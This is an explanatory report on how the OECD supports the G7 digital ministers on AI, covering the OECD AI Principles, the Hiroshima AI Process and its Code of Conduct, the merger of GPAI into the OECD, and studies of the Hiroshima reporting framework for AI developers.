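# The OECD's work for the G7 digital ministers on AI

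## How the OECD came to work for the G7 on AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris, does much of the analysis and some of the administration for the AI initiatives of the G7's digital and technology ministers, who still decide what the G7 adopts. The two have dealt with each other on AI since 2016. In that time the OECD has written reports for the ministers, hosted a partnership that two G7 governments proposed and, since 2025, run the scheme through which AI developers report on a G7 code of conduct.

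### Two bodies with overlapping members

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. The group has no permanent staff and no formal powers. *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., describes its main business as coordinating the members' policies and exchanging views. Each year one member holds the presidency, sets the agenda and hosts the meetings with its own officials. *G7/8 Digital Ministers Meetings*, by the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, lists meetings from Takamatsu in Japan (2016) and Turin (2017) to Montréal (2025) and Paris (May 2026). The United States takes over the presidency in 2027.

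The arrangement keeps the group informal, but it leaves nobody in charge of work that lasts longer than a year. A code of conduct for companies, for instance, needs someone to collect evidence on who follows it and to revise the questions when the technology changes. At Takamatsu the ministers promised to follow up their joint declaration only "at the Presidency's discretion". Andrew Wyckoff, then the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, was describing his own employer's services when he listed the G7's "knowledge partner", the OECD, among the group's strengths. He wrote in *Approaches to AI Regulation and Global Governance* (Wyckoff, 2023) that the OECD "adds continuity and aids implementation and follow-up".

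The OECD has the staff and money that the G7 lacks. Its Secretariat has more than 3,500 employees, by the OECD's count, and its 38 member countries fund it through assessed and voluntary contributions under a two-year programme of work. All seven G7 countries are members, along with 31 others, including Australia, Chile, Korea, Poland and Türkiye. The OECD's top body is the Council, which is made up of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission and, according to the OECD, takes decisions by consensus. The G7 countries therefore need the other members to agree to the work they request, or at least not to object.

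Below the Council, more than 300 committees and groups do the detailed work. The Digital Policy Committee, made up of delegates from member governments, is responsible for AI. It grew out of a committee that the Council set up in 1982. In 2022 it created an official body for AI, the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO). A separate network of volunteer experts from companies, universities, trade unions and civil society advises it. Under the OECD's terms of reference, these experts make no official decisions and issue no guidance on the organisation's behalf. The Secretariat coordinates them. OECD texts on AI can therefore differ in standing, since a Council Recommendation commits the governments politically and a Secretariat report does not commit them at all.

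### From Takamatsu to the AI Principles

The G7's ministers for information and communication technology met in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April 2016, their first such meeting in about 20 years. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2016), Japan proposed a study of the social and economic effects of "networked AI" and wanted to link it to a discussion of possible principles for developing such systems. The OECD attended as an observer, alongside the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

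In their joint declaration (2016), the G7 ministers mentioned AI only once, in a list of emerging technologies that also included 5G and robotics. The idea of principles went into a G7 annex (2016) of optional projects, where only Japan, Germany and Italy put their names to it. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) traces the first proposal for international governance of AI to Takamatsu, and describes the G7 meetings of 2016 and 2017 as the catalyst for the OECD's principles. The 2016 texts support a weaker claim, that three governments wanted to study the matter and the OECD was present. The link became firmer in 2017, when Italy's presidency wrote that it looked forward to more understanding of AI cooperation, "supported by the OECD". By then the OECD was doing its own work on AI, with a foresight forum in 2016 and an international conference in 2017.

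In May 2018 the OECD's digital committee agreed to form a group of experts to work out what principles for trustworthy AI should cover. More than 50 people from government, business, trade unions, civil society and academia took part in its four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. Government delegates then turned the group's paper into a draft recommendation, which they approved in March. On 22 May 2019 the OECD Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its contents are usually called the OECD AI Principles.

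Five of them concern everyone who builds, deploys or operates AI. In the current wording they are:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequalities.
- Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The heading also names fairness and privacy; the shorter one of 2019 was "Human-centred values and fairness".
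- Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should have enough information to challenge its output.
- Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or retire them when they risk causing undue harm.
- Accountability. Those responsible should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable and manage risks at every stage of a system's life.

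Another five points are recommendations to governments. They should invest in AI research and development, and help build up the data, computing power and other infrastructure that AI needs. They should adapt their rules to let developers test systems in controlled settings and to make the rules compatible with those of other countries. They should train people and ease the transition for workers. They should also cooperate internationally, including on technical standards and comparable statistics.

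In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted the text, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from it. The G20 includes China, India and other large economies outside the OECD. Japan, which had raised the subject at Takamatsu, hosted the meeting.

The OECD has revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 the Council updated the definition of an "AI system", partly to make clear that it covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The May 2024 revision added passages on misinformation and on intentional and unintentional misuse, the language on overriding or decommissioning a harmful system, and an explicit reference to environmental sustainability. It also put more weight on making national rules compatible, because countries had begun to write so many of them.

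### What adherence obliges a country to do

For AI, the OECD chose a Recommendation, which has no legal force, over a Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain. A country that adheres to the Recommendation makes a political commitment, and the other adherents expect it to do its best to carry it out. It does not have to pass an AI law or set up a regulator. Eight countries outside the OECD had also adhered by December 2023, including Brazil, Egypt, Singapore and Ukraine.

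The OECD follows up on the Recommendation, which is not legally binding, by inviting national contact points twice a year to report new AI policies for a public database. Its digital committee also reports to the Council at longer intervals. In its first full review, the OECD (2024) concluded that governments were implementing the Recommendation and noted that 41 of the 46 adhering countries had a national AI strategy, compared with only a few countries in 2017. This is weak evidence of the Recommendation's influence, because the governments describe their own policies and many would have written a strategy anyway. Stronger evidence is that the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, both legally binding, adopted the OECD's updated definition of an AI system.

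### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan held the G7 presidency again in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. At their Hiroshima summit in May, the leaders acknowledged that governance had not kept pace with the technology and told their digital ministers to start a "Hiroshima AI process" on generative AI. The ministers were to work through a G7 working group, "in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI", and hold discussions by the end of the year (English text reproduced by Japan's Cabinet Office in *Ｇ７広島サミット*, 2023). Suggested topics included copyright, transparency and disinformation from abroad.

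Canada and France conceived the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) around the time of their G7 presidencies in 2018 and 2019, and it began work in 2020. G7 leaders encouraged organisations such as the OECD to consider analysing the effects of policy, and GPAI to carry out practical projects.

At an online meeting on 7 September, the G7 ministers (2023) endorsed an OECD report on generative AI for presentation to the leaders and published ten possible principles for developers of advanced systems. On 30 October, the leaders welcomed the finished Guiding Principles and a Code of Conduct that sets them out in more detail. In the same statement (G7, 2023), they instructed ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year, again in cooperation with GPAI and the OECD. The ministers endorsed the framework on 1 December (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, *Enhancements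 and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, 2024).

The list grew from ten points in September to eleven in October. The new point covers the quality of training data and the protection of personal data and intellectual property, subjects the ministers had said in September they would continue to consider.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary. It builds on the OECD AI Principles but is much more concrete and applies only to organisations that develop the most advanced models. The first action says developers should test their systems before and during deployment, using both internal and outside testers. They should look for risks such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The third action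 is to publish a report on each significant new release, including the results of safety evaluations and the system's limitations. The sixth covers security, including the protection of model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) against theft and insiders. The seventh is to use watermarks or similar techniques, where feasible, so that people can recognise AI-generated content.

Other actions are looser. The ninth, for example, is to prioritise AI that addresses "the world's greatest challenges", such as climate and health, and it seems hard to fail. The G7 asked organisations to follow the whole list while governments worked on more lasting rules, and let each jurisdiction apply it in its own way. It also promised to develop proposals for monitoring tools in consultation with the OECD, GPAI and others. That promise led to the reporting framework, a public questionnaire for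 developers that the OECD operates.

### Adviser, drafter, host and operator

By 2026 the OECD was doing several jobs for the G7, some more influential than others. The table gives one example of each.

| Role | Example | What the OECD does | What others keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Discussion paper on the benefits of AI openness, 2026 | Supplies analysis | Ministers issued their own "Vision" on openness and referred to the paper |
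| Drafter | Report on generative AI, 2023 | Wrote the text from the G7 working group's input | Ministers endorsed the report and chose what to do next |
| Host of a secretariat | GPAI, from 2020 | Housed the partnership's secretariat | Centres in Montréal and Paris oversaw the expert work |
| Operator of a scheme | Hiroshima reporting framework, from 2025 | Runs the questionnaire and publishes the answers | The G7 sets the Code of Conduct; developers choose whether to answer |

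Ministers can ignore an adviser without consequence. A drafter has more influence, because ministers who start from someone else's text tend to keep part of its structure. The operator of a scheme constantly makes small choices that no minister will look at, such as how to word a question or lay out a website. None of these roles includes the power to decide for the G7, though an organisation that runs a scheme can easily end up shaping it.

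The G7 has no secretariat, at the OECD or anywhere else. The OECD acts as a secretariat only for particular schemes, such as GPAI or the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership, which the G7 leaders endorsed in 2023 for cooperation on cross-border data flows. Some commentators use the word more loosely. Brookings, for example, applies it, in quotation marks, to the whole network of institutions that provides continuity while presidencies rotate.

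The ministers use a more modest term. In the declaration they issued in Montréal on 9 December 2025, the G7 ministers (2025) welcomed the OECD "as knowledge partner", meaning an outside body that contributes analysis and drafts but has no vote. On the reporting framework, they "encourage" the OECD to explore ways of making participation easier, for instance through guidance that helps users understand the published reports. The G7 leaders had also used "encourage" for the OECD at Hiroshima, but "task" for their own ministers. Diplomats use "encourage" freely, so the choice of verb may not mean much, but it matches the OECD's legal position, which is that it answers to its own Council.

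The OECD shares the title of "knowledge partner" with others. In Paris on 29 May 2026 the G7 ministers (2026) thanked their "knowledge partners", notably the OECD and the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that had helped with the document on AI openness. But the OECD is the partner the G7 keeps inviting. When the ministers met online on 20 October 2026 to discuss the security of the most advanced AI models, it was the only international organisation to join them, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. The French chair's statement listed existing work the G7 could draw on, including AIGO, the reporting framework, the international standards bodies and the network of government institutes that measure and evaluate advanced AI.

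## The case for relying on the OECD

Supporters of the arrangement say the OECD offers continuity between G7 presidencies, expertise, stable funding, and a way to extend the G7's work to many more governments. Andrew Wyckoff makes the fullest version of this argument in his 2024 Brookings commentary on GPAI. Wyckoff, by then a former OECD director, knew GPAI's problems first-hand but also had a stake in how people judged the OECD's solution to them.

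Wyckoff observes that governments no longer set up big treaty organisations as they did after 1945. Instead, they work through what he calls "regime complexes", sets of institutions that partly overlap and have no common head. In such a network, a small, like-minded group such as the G7 can agree on something quickly, and an organisation with staff and more members can then maintain the agreement and spread it. He concedes that this takes coordination and may produce some incoherence, but thinks it "less prone to capture" than a centralised system. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), which Wyckoff co-wrote, goes further, arguing that no other form of international cooperation can respond to the pace of AI development.

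Cost is another argument for relying on the OECD. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least five to seven million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. Rich governments could afford this, but they would have to take the money from another programme or accept it, with conditions, from large technology companies or wealthy states. The G7 governments already pay for the OECD, and its committees would meet anyway.

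### Expertise: the 2023 report on generative AI

The OECD held an online roundtable of experts on generative AI ten days after the Hiroshima summit closed on 21 May 2023. According to the OECD's *Generative AI Expert Meeting May 2023 Summary* (2023), the organisers invited the co-chairs and prospective members of a new expert group on the future of AI. The co-chairs included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics. Japanese officials could have invited the same people, but the OECD was already recruiting them.

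The OECD's main contribution that year was a report for the ministers, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The Secretariat sent the G7 members a questionnaire about the technology's opportunities and risks, and added to the report a short overview of how generative AI had developed over time and in different countries. It compiled and drafted the text in July and August, in time for the ministers' September meeting.

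Among the opportunities, the G7 ministers picked out productivity gains, innovation and entrepreneurship, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis. Their concerns were transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety. Philippe Dufresne, Canada's Privacy Commissioner, told parliamentarians on 25 October 2023 that disinformation had worried the G7 most and that privacy came third (openparliament.ca, 2023). Other testimony on openparliament.ca puts copyright second and exaggerated bias and discrimination after privacy. Dufresne cited the ranking to argue that protecting privacy mattered, so within weeks the report was useful to a national regulator as well as to the ministers who had asked for it.

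The report then informed the Hiroshima negotiations. In December the G7 ministers made it one of four elements of their policy framework, alongside the guiding principles, the Code of Conduct and a set of joint projects, and acknowledged its "important role as input" to the principles and the Code. Its influence is easiest to trace in the projects. G7 members had used the report to propose research on ways to detect AI-enabled disinformation, and the ministers cited that proposal in September. They also backed the Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI, in which the OECD, GPAI, UNESCO and other partners set out to test ideas for countering disinformation.

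The link to the Code is looser. Its actions on watermarking, personal data and intellectual property match the governments' three highest concerns. But its first action deals with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, none of which were among the four risks that Dufresne listed. The negotiators evidently drew this action, the most safety-related part of the text, from other sources.

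The ranking deserves some caution. A questionnaire to G7 members can have at most eight respondents, counting the European Union, so one government with a different view could reorder the list. The leaders had also already suggested copyright, transparency and disinformation as topics in May, and the ministers described the OECD's stocktaking as "based on priorities highlighted" in the leaders' communiqué. It is therefore not very surprising that disinformation and copyright ranked highest. The answers show what governments were worried about, not how likely or severe each harm was.

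The OECD calls the results "a snapshot in time", indicative of trends in the first half of 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for about half a year. That was probably good enough for the ministers, who needed a common list as the basis for a negotiation due to end in December, and got one in time. But collecting and arranging the answers of a few governments takes organisation more than deep technical knowledge, so the report is better evidence of the OECD's speed and contacts than of its expertise on AI.

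### Continuity: data flows and small firms

The Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP) is the clearest case of the G7 giving the OECD work meant to continue beyond a single presidency. It concerns data flows and affects AI only indirectly. Developers often train and run AI systems on data from several countries, so rules on moving data affect their work, but the IAP was not set up to assess AI systems or write principles for them.

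Its purpose is to put into practice "data free flow with trust", which Abe Shinzo, then Japan's prime minister, presented at Davos in January 2019. The idea is that data should be able to cross borders freely as long as governments deal with the risks to privacy, security and intellectual property that make people and regulators reluctant to let it leave the country. Countries disagree about how much protection is enough, so the G7 looked for ways to make different national rules work together rather than replace them with a single set.

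Three G7 presidencies in a row worked on the subject. The G7's *Concept Paper on Establishing an Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP)* (2023) describes the roadmap that the United Kingdom's presidency produced in 2021, which covered rules that keep data inside a country, cooperation between regulators, government access to data, and data sharing in priority sectors. Germany followed with an action plan in 2022. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the ministers endorsed an institution, the IAP, in the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), adopted at Takasaki on 30 April. The G7 leaders endorsed it three weeks later.

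In an annex that Japan's Digital Agency quotes in *Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP)*, the ministers wrote that the OECD's "attributes" and its existing work on data governance, privacy and the digital economy made it "well-suited" to the task. They did not compare it with another host. The agency's chart of the planned structure suggests that the OECD was also a practical choice because it already had committees in which member countries decide on data policy. The IAP could attach a working group to these committees for each project. Officials, outside experts and other interested parties would sit in these groups and report their findings to the committee.

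In the concept paper of 1 December 2023, the ministers asked the IAP to consider four projects first:

- Make national rules on cross-border data transfers easier to find, possibly through an international repository.
- Look for common ground between those rules, and for shared ways of complying with them in particular sectors, such as cross-border payments.
- Document uses of privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations work with data while exposing less of it.
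- Promote the OECD's own principles on government access to data, and get more countries to align with them.

The last project used a G7 initiative to support an OECD text, which shows how closely the two bodies' interests had converged. The wording also shows a drawback of relying on another institution. In April the ministers had hoped to launch the IAP "in the coming months", but in December they were still welcoming "ongoing discussions at the OECD" about how to realise it.

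Supporters can fairly say that the IAP gave the work a home that did not change with the G7 presidency each January. Britain, Germany and Japan kept data flows on the agenda for three years before the IAP had a host, which weakens the broader claim that the G7 loses track of its work without the OECD. However, they had nowhere to run projects. The 2023 documents set out a sensible design for that, but they were written to establish the IAP, so they cannot show whether its projects made it easier to send data abroad.

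The OECD's work on small firms is a more recent example of the continuity between presidencies that its supporters value, and one more closely tied to AI. For Canada's presidency in 2025, the OECD wrote a discussion paper on how small and medium-sized enterprises use AI. The ministers drew on it for the G7's *SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), which includes the paper's comparison of adoption rates across the group. Adoption had been rising in all G7 countries, but small firms lagged behind large ones everywhere, and information technology and professional services were well ahead of other sectors. The OECD continued this work after France took over the presidency. According to *G7 France*, a volume for the 2026 summit at Évian, it was developing an online tool to help small firms assess whether they are ready for AI, while also revising the Hiroshima reporting framework.

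### Money and reach: the Global Partnership on AI

GPAI is the supporters' favourite example, because Canada and France first tried to build something more independent. Canada proposed an International Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. France joined in, and the two countries presented the plan to the G7 leaders at Biarritz in 2019. Every member except the United States supported it.

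In Brookings' account, Canada and France saw the panel partly as a check on the free-market American approach, and relations with Washington were already strained. The United States agreed to join in 2020, in part to shape the new body and build a coalition that would isolate China. The first Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change, so the panel became a "partnership". The United States also backed housing the secretariat at the OECD and suggested the OECD AI Principles as GPAI's foundation. The OECD's role in GPAI therefore resulted from bargaining within the G7 as well as from administrative convenience.

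GPAI started with 15 members and a divided structure. Besides the secretariat, it had two national centres, CEIMIA in Montréal and Inria in Paris, which oversaw the working groups where experts studied subjects such as data governance and the future of work. Other member countries felt that the two founders, Canada and France, controlled the substance of the work, and even the OECD had no clear way to contribute.

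The structure also made it harder to raise money. Governments find it nearly impossible to fund another government's centre, and GPAI had attracted members by telling them that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. Uncertain funding led to frequent staff changes.

Wyckoff regards the dispute over GPAI's mission as the most basic problem. Many experts joined expecting to recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would do that, in places such as the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical tools. Frustrated experts produced little of use. Meanwhile, the OECD worked with its own expert network on a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a way to track AI incidents, and experts who wanted results moved towards the OECD.

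The agreement under which Canada, France and the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat was due to end in December 2023. Members failed to negotiate a new one and extended the old one by six months. A concept note by GPAI (2024), drafted at members' request by the secretariat based at the OECD, describes what followed. A working group that began with 18 members met five times and offered two options, a secretariat outside the OECD or a joint partnership with it. GPAI's Executive Council chose the partnership on 7 March 2024 and approved the detailed terms on 26 June. Ministers then had two days to object, with silence counting as consent. The hosting agreement expired on 30 June, so members who preferred independence would have needed another host and another source of money by then.

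India, which chaired GPAI, hosted the ministers who announced the result in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July. The main changes were these:

| | GPAI before July 2024 | Integrated partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 29 | 44 |
| Paying for the secretariat | Contributions of €54,000 | Mostly the OECD's core budget, plus a proposed €20,000 a year from members that do not pay into it |
| Experts | A separate group under the Montréal and Paris centres | One community, merged with the OECD's expert network |
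| Decisions | GPAI's own councils | Consensus of all 44 members, under OECD rules of procedure |

The supporters' financial case is strong. Six of the 44 countries are outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. If each paid the proposed fee, they would contribute a total of €120,000 a year, a small fraction of what Wyckoff thinks a new body needs. The OECD's members cover most of the rest through dues they already pay, and combining two secretariats saves on administration. Some of the earlier piecemeal arrangements remain. Canada, France and Japan still fund their own support centres in Montréal, Paris and Tokyo (the Tokyo centre was added later), and the country that chairs the ministers' annual meeting has to pay for it.

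GPAI's members worried about what they would give up. At the end of 2023 their ministers had promised to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity", and GPAI (2024) repeated the phrase in the New Delhi declaration that announced the integration. When the Executive Council chose the partnership in March, it asked for terms that would keep the GPAI name, include a range of countries, serve the members and leave room for experts. One member, unnamed in the concept note, later asked for clearer language on equal footing and budget oversight. The Council wanted the role of the support centres spelled out.

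The partnership's terms give members outside the OECD the same rights as OECD members in every discussion and decision, including those on new members and the programme of work. The Secretariat was also preparing to recruit their nationals. These arrangements go further than ordinary observer status and address the old complaint that two founders ran everything. Equality is limited in budget matters, because the budget the partnership approves is ultimately part of the OECD's overall budget.

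The bargain was more mixed for the experts. The chairs of their working groups sit in the Plenary, the partnership's main decision-making body, where they may speak but not take part in decisions. A report needs the Plenary's approval to carry the GPAI name. Experts who want to work outside the agreed programme can publish under a related brand after members have had three weeks to comment, but the partnership will not fund the work. Brookings argues for accepting these limits. In the OECD, experts get access to most documents and can talk directly to the officials who draft recommendations. The experts had been frustrated that they had too little influence on policy, so many may well have found the exchange worthwhile, although it left them more dependent on governments' approval.

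The case for relying on the OECD is weaker on reach than on money. The OECD (2024) presented the partnership as 44 countries across six continents, open to developing and emerging economies that commit to the OECD Recommendation on AI, but 38 of the 44 were already OECD members. GPAI had nearly doubled its membership in four years, from 15 to 29, while it was short of money and unsure of its purpose. Wyckoff calls this growth GPAI's "most demonstrable success" and credits Canadian and French diplomacy for it.

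The Friends Group, made up of countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process, followed a similar pattern. Kishida Fumio, then Japan's prime minister, launched it on 2 May 2024 at the OECD's annual ministerial meeting with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa note. By September it had 53, including Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. The OECD gave Kishida access to governments that were likely to join. Recruiting others has depended mostly on diplomacy by individual G7 countries.

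## What the Hiroshima reporting framework has achieved

The reporting framework is the best test of whether a scheme run by the OECD changes anything, because participants' answers are public and three research teams have studied them. It has collected a lot of information about how organisations manage AI risks, and some participants say that writing a report improved coordination between their departments. None of the three teams showed that the framework led a company to build or release a model differently.

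### From Trento to the questionnaire

The G7 ministers committed in Trento on 15 March 2024 to developing ways to monitor how organisations apply the Code of Conduct. According to the Italian presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the ministers' working group then asked the OECD to find and develop suitable mechanisms. The G7 leaders reaffirmed the plan in their Apulia communiqué that June. The working group oversaw the drafting, and the OECD presented the first draft after months of discussion with governments and outside experts.

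*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 organisations that helped to shape the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) framework. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and a few non-commercial bodies such as DFKI, a German research centre. The companies that would have to answer the questions therefore helped to write them. This is normal for a voluntary scheme, since companies can decline to take part, but it makes it less likely that the questions will cover anything they would rather not publish.

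The OECD tested the draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries. The organisations included large technology companies, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI systems. Five of the countries were outside the G7 (Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland). No organisations from France or Italy took part. The G7 members received the results on 18 September. In October, when the ministers issued their statement, the Italian presidency said the remaining work was to compare the draft with other reporting schemes, shorten it where possible, build an online form and propose a brand for participants. The framework opened on 7 February 2025.

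The G7 governments asked for the scheme and supervised it, while the OECD did most of the drafting, testing and building.

### How version 1 worked

The first questionnaire, published as the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections.

| Section | Questions | Example of what it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | Whether outside experts help to identify risks |
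| Risk management and information security | 8 | How the organisation protects unreleased model weights |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Which test results it makes public |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | How it shares information about incidents |
| Content authentication | 2 | Whether it labels or watermarks AI-generated content |
| Research and investment | 4 | What research it does to reduce social and environmental risks |
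| Human and global interests | 4 | Whether it supports digital literacy |

Nearly all the questions were open, with no limit on the length of answers, and many were more general than the Code. The questionnaire did not mention any of the severe dangers in the Code's first action, such as weapons of mass destruction. One question was how an organisation classified risks, "such as unreasonable risks", but respondents chose which risks to discuss, so a developer could complete the form without discussing those dangers. Another question was whether an organisation used metrics to evaluate risk, but it did not have to give the results.

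Organisations had to confirm that their answers were accurate, and the OECD published the answers in full without scoring or auditing them. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the Secretariat checks only that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. Participants must report again at least every 12 months.

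The scheme has no fines, but the OECD can remove an organisation from the list of participants it displays under the scheme's brand. It can do so if a yearly report is overdue, or if the organisation is found to have given inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. The Secretariat does not check the substance of reports, so it would probably have to learn of such a case from someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee.

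### Two answers to the same question

The form's first question is how the organisation defines and classifies AI risks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Microsoft answered it on the same day in separate reports, each titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

| | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | One sentence that refers readers to a section of its website | Several paragraphs and lists |
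| Severe risks named | None in the answer itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy |
| Response to high risk | None in the answer itself | More review and safeguards before deployment; a pause if it cannot reduce the risk enough |
| Length of the whole report | 10 pages | 60 pages |

Microsoft's answer is much more useful to someone who reads only the reports. The OECD published it as submitted, including an introductory paragraph that appears twice. However, the comparison is weak evidence of which company manages risk better. Anthropic referred readers to its own published material, including a detailed document on its latest model, and its direct answers were specific, for instance about staff training. But a company can change its website at any time, so a later reader cannot be sure what Anthropic's answer was in April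 2025.

### Who has reported

Published totals differ because people counted at different times. The OECD dates every report, which makes it possible to reconcile them.

| Date | Total | Newly published |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | 19 | The first round |
| 28 May 2025 | 20 | TELUS Digital |
| 18 November 2025 | 24 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA |
| 29 December 2025 | 25 | Infosys, the last report under version 1 |
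| 2 October 2026 | 31 | The first reports under version 2.0, counted afresh |
| 19 November 2026 | 35 | Four more under version 2.0 |

Sixteen of the 31 came from organisations that had already reported in 2025, so the reports published up to October 2026 cover 40 organisations in all. These organisations vary widely. OpenAI, Google and a preparatory school in Korea all reported in the first round.

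Participation seems to depend heavily on which governments promote the framework. Nine of the 25 reports in the first round came from Japan, which had started the Hiroshima process, and none came from France. After France took over the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0, French organisations submitted nine of the 31 reports.

The yearly reporting cycle has not yet worked as intended. None of the organisations that reported in spring 2025 had published an update a year later. The OECD was partly responsible because it was rewriting the form. In March 2026, it announced in its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* that a new version would be available shortly.

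### Comparability

The OECD's own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), summarised the practices described in the first 20 reports under the questionnaire's seven themes. The OECD later wrote on its website that the paper analysed all 25 reports, but the last five arrived after it was published on 25 September.

In April and May 2025, Ema and her colleagues, three researchers at Japanese universities, interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 participants, usually those who had drafted the answers. Seven of the companies were Japanese and four American. The researchers spent 30 to 45 minutes with each company and promised anonymity. On 3 June they discussed the results at a meeting in Tokyo with most of the interviewees, as well as officials and academics.

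The broadest study came from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework or might use it. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey does not represent the AI industry. Researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation.

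All three studies found that the reports were hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues found that they ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and only one concentrated on a model. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers (organisations that put AI systems into use), while the rest took a mixed or different approach. A third of the reports relied extensively on links to other material.

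The interviews by Ema and her colleagues suggest that confusion explains part of this. Many interviewees could not tell what some questions were for or how much detail to give. They also had different readers in mind, including regulators, business customers, shareholders and students looking for a job. A report for engineers at a client company will differ from one for the general public.

The open format had not attracted many small organisations. By the OECD's size classes, 18 of Bogen and colleagues' 24 organisations were large. They heard that the format's freedom put organisations off, because someone had to spend time deciding what to include. Some interviewees made the usual argument for the open format, that it brings more organisations in. They said the loose definition of "advanced AI" let companies working with small language models or AI agents take part. Bogen and colleagues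 agree that a rigid form could be irrelevant or misleading for some participants.

Companies were more hostile to scoring, and some participants objected strongly when Ema and her colleagues showed the Tokyo meeting a sample ranking. The researchers also opposed simple rankings, because they thought companies would start working on their scores instead of their transparency. This worry is reasonable, though a ranking would have exposed many of the people who raised it at the meeting. Bogen and colleagues point out a drawback to avoiding rankings, which is that a company with strong practices gains little by reporting if outsiders cannot tell strong practices from weak ones.

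### Verification

The reports contain little that would help a reader check whether a company does what it describes. Organisations described safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Bogen and colleagues also found that most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or piloting. Some of the companies under the most public scrutiny could have given the most detail, but they gave less than others and referred readers to their own documents.

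The questions encouraged vague answers. Many were about whether an organisation did something, so it could reply that it had a privacy policy without explaining how it kept personal details out of its training data. Including more numbers in the reports would help only up to a point, since Microsoft warns in its report that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings.

The studies differ on audits. Ema and colleagues suggest handling audits outside the framework, so as not to discourage volunteers. Bogen and colleagues want the reports to state whether anyone has independently audited part of the content and, if so, who did it, when, and what they found. The two proposals are compatible, because a company could disclose an existing audit without the OECD having to commission one.

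Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, give Brookings general, unrestricted funds. Joshua Meltzer, who co-wrote the Brookings study, had joined Amazon Web Services by the time it appeared, and another co-author, Karen Kornbluh, is a former US ambassador to the OECD. The study says that donations did not influence its findings. Its criticisms are probably more reliable than its judgement that the framework "provides significant value", because several of the criticisms apply to the donors.

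### Effects on companies

The best-supported effect is on companies' internal organisation. Many of the people Ema and her colleagues interviewed said that collecting the answers made departments talk to each other and build a shared understanding of who was responsible for what. The OECD heard the same from several participants, and Bogen and her colleagues describe reporting as a way to find gaps and bring scattered policies together.

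The benefit probably varied with how much work a company had to do. Some interviewees mainly rearranged already public information, while others had to collect new data and prepare more documents. The evidence comes largely from people who had chosen to take part, and often from those who wrote the reports. The Brookings survey asked submitters whether reporting had helped change internal policy, but the study gives no tally of their answers.

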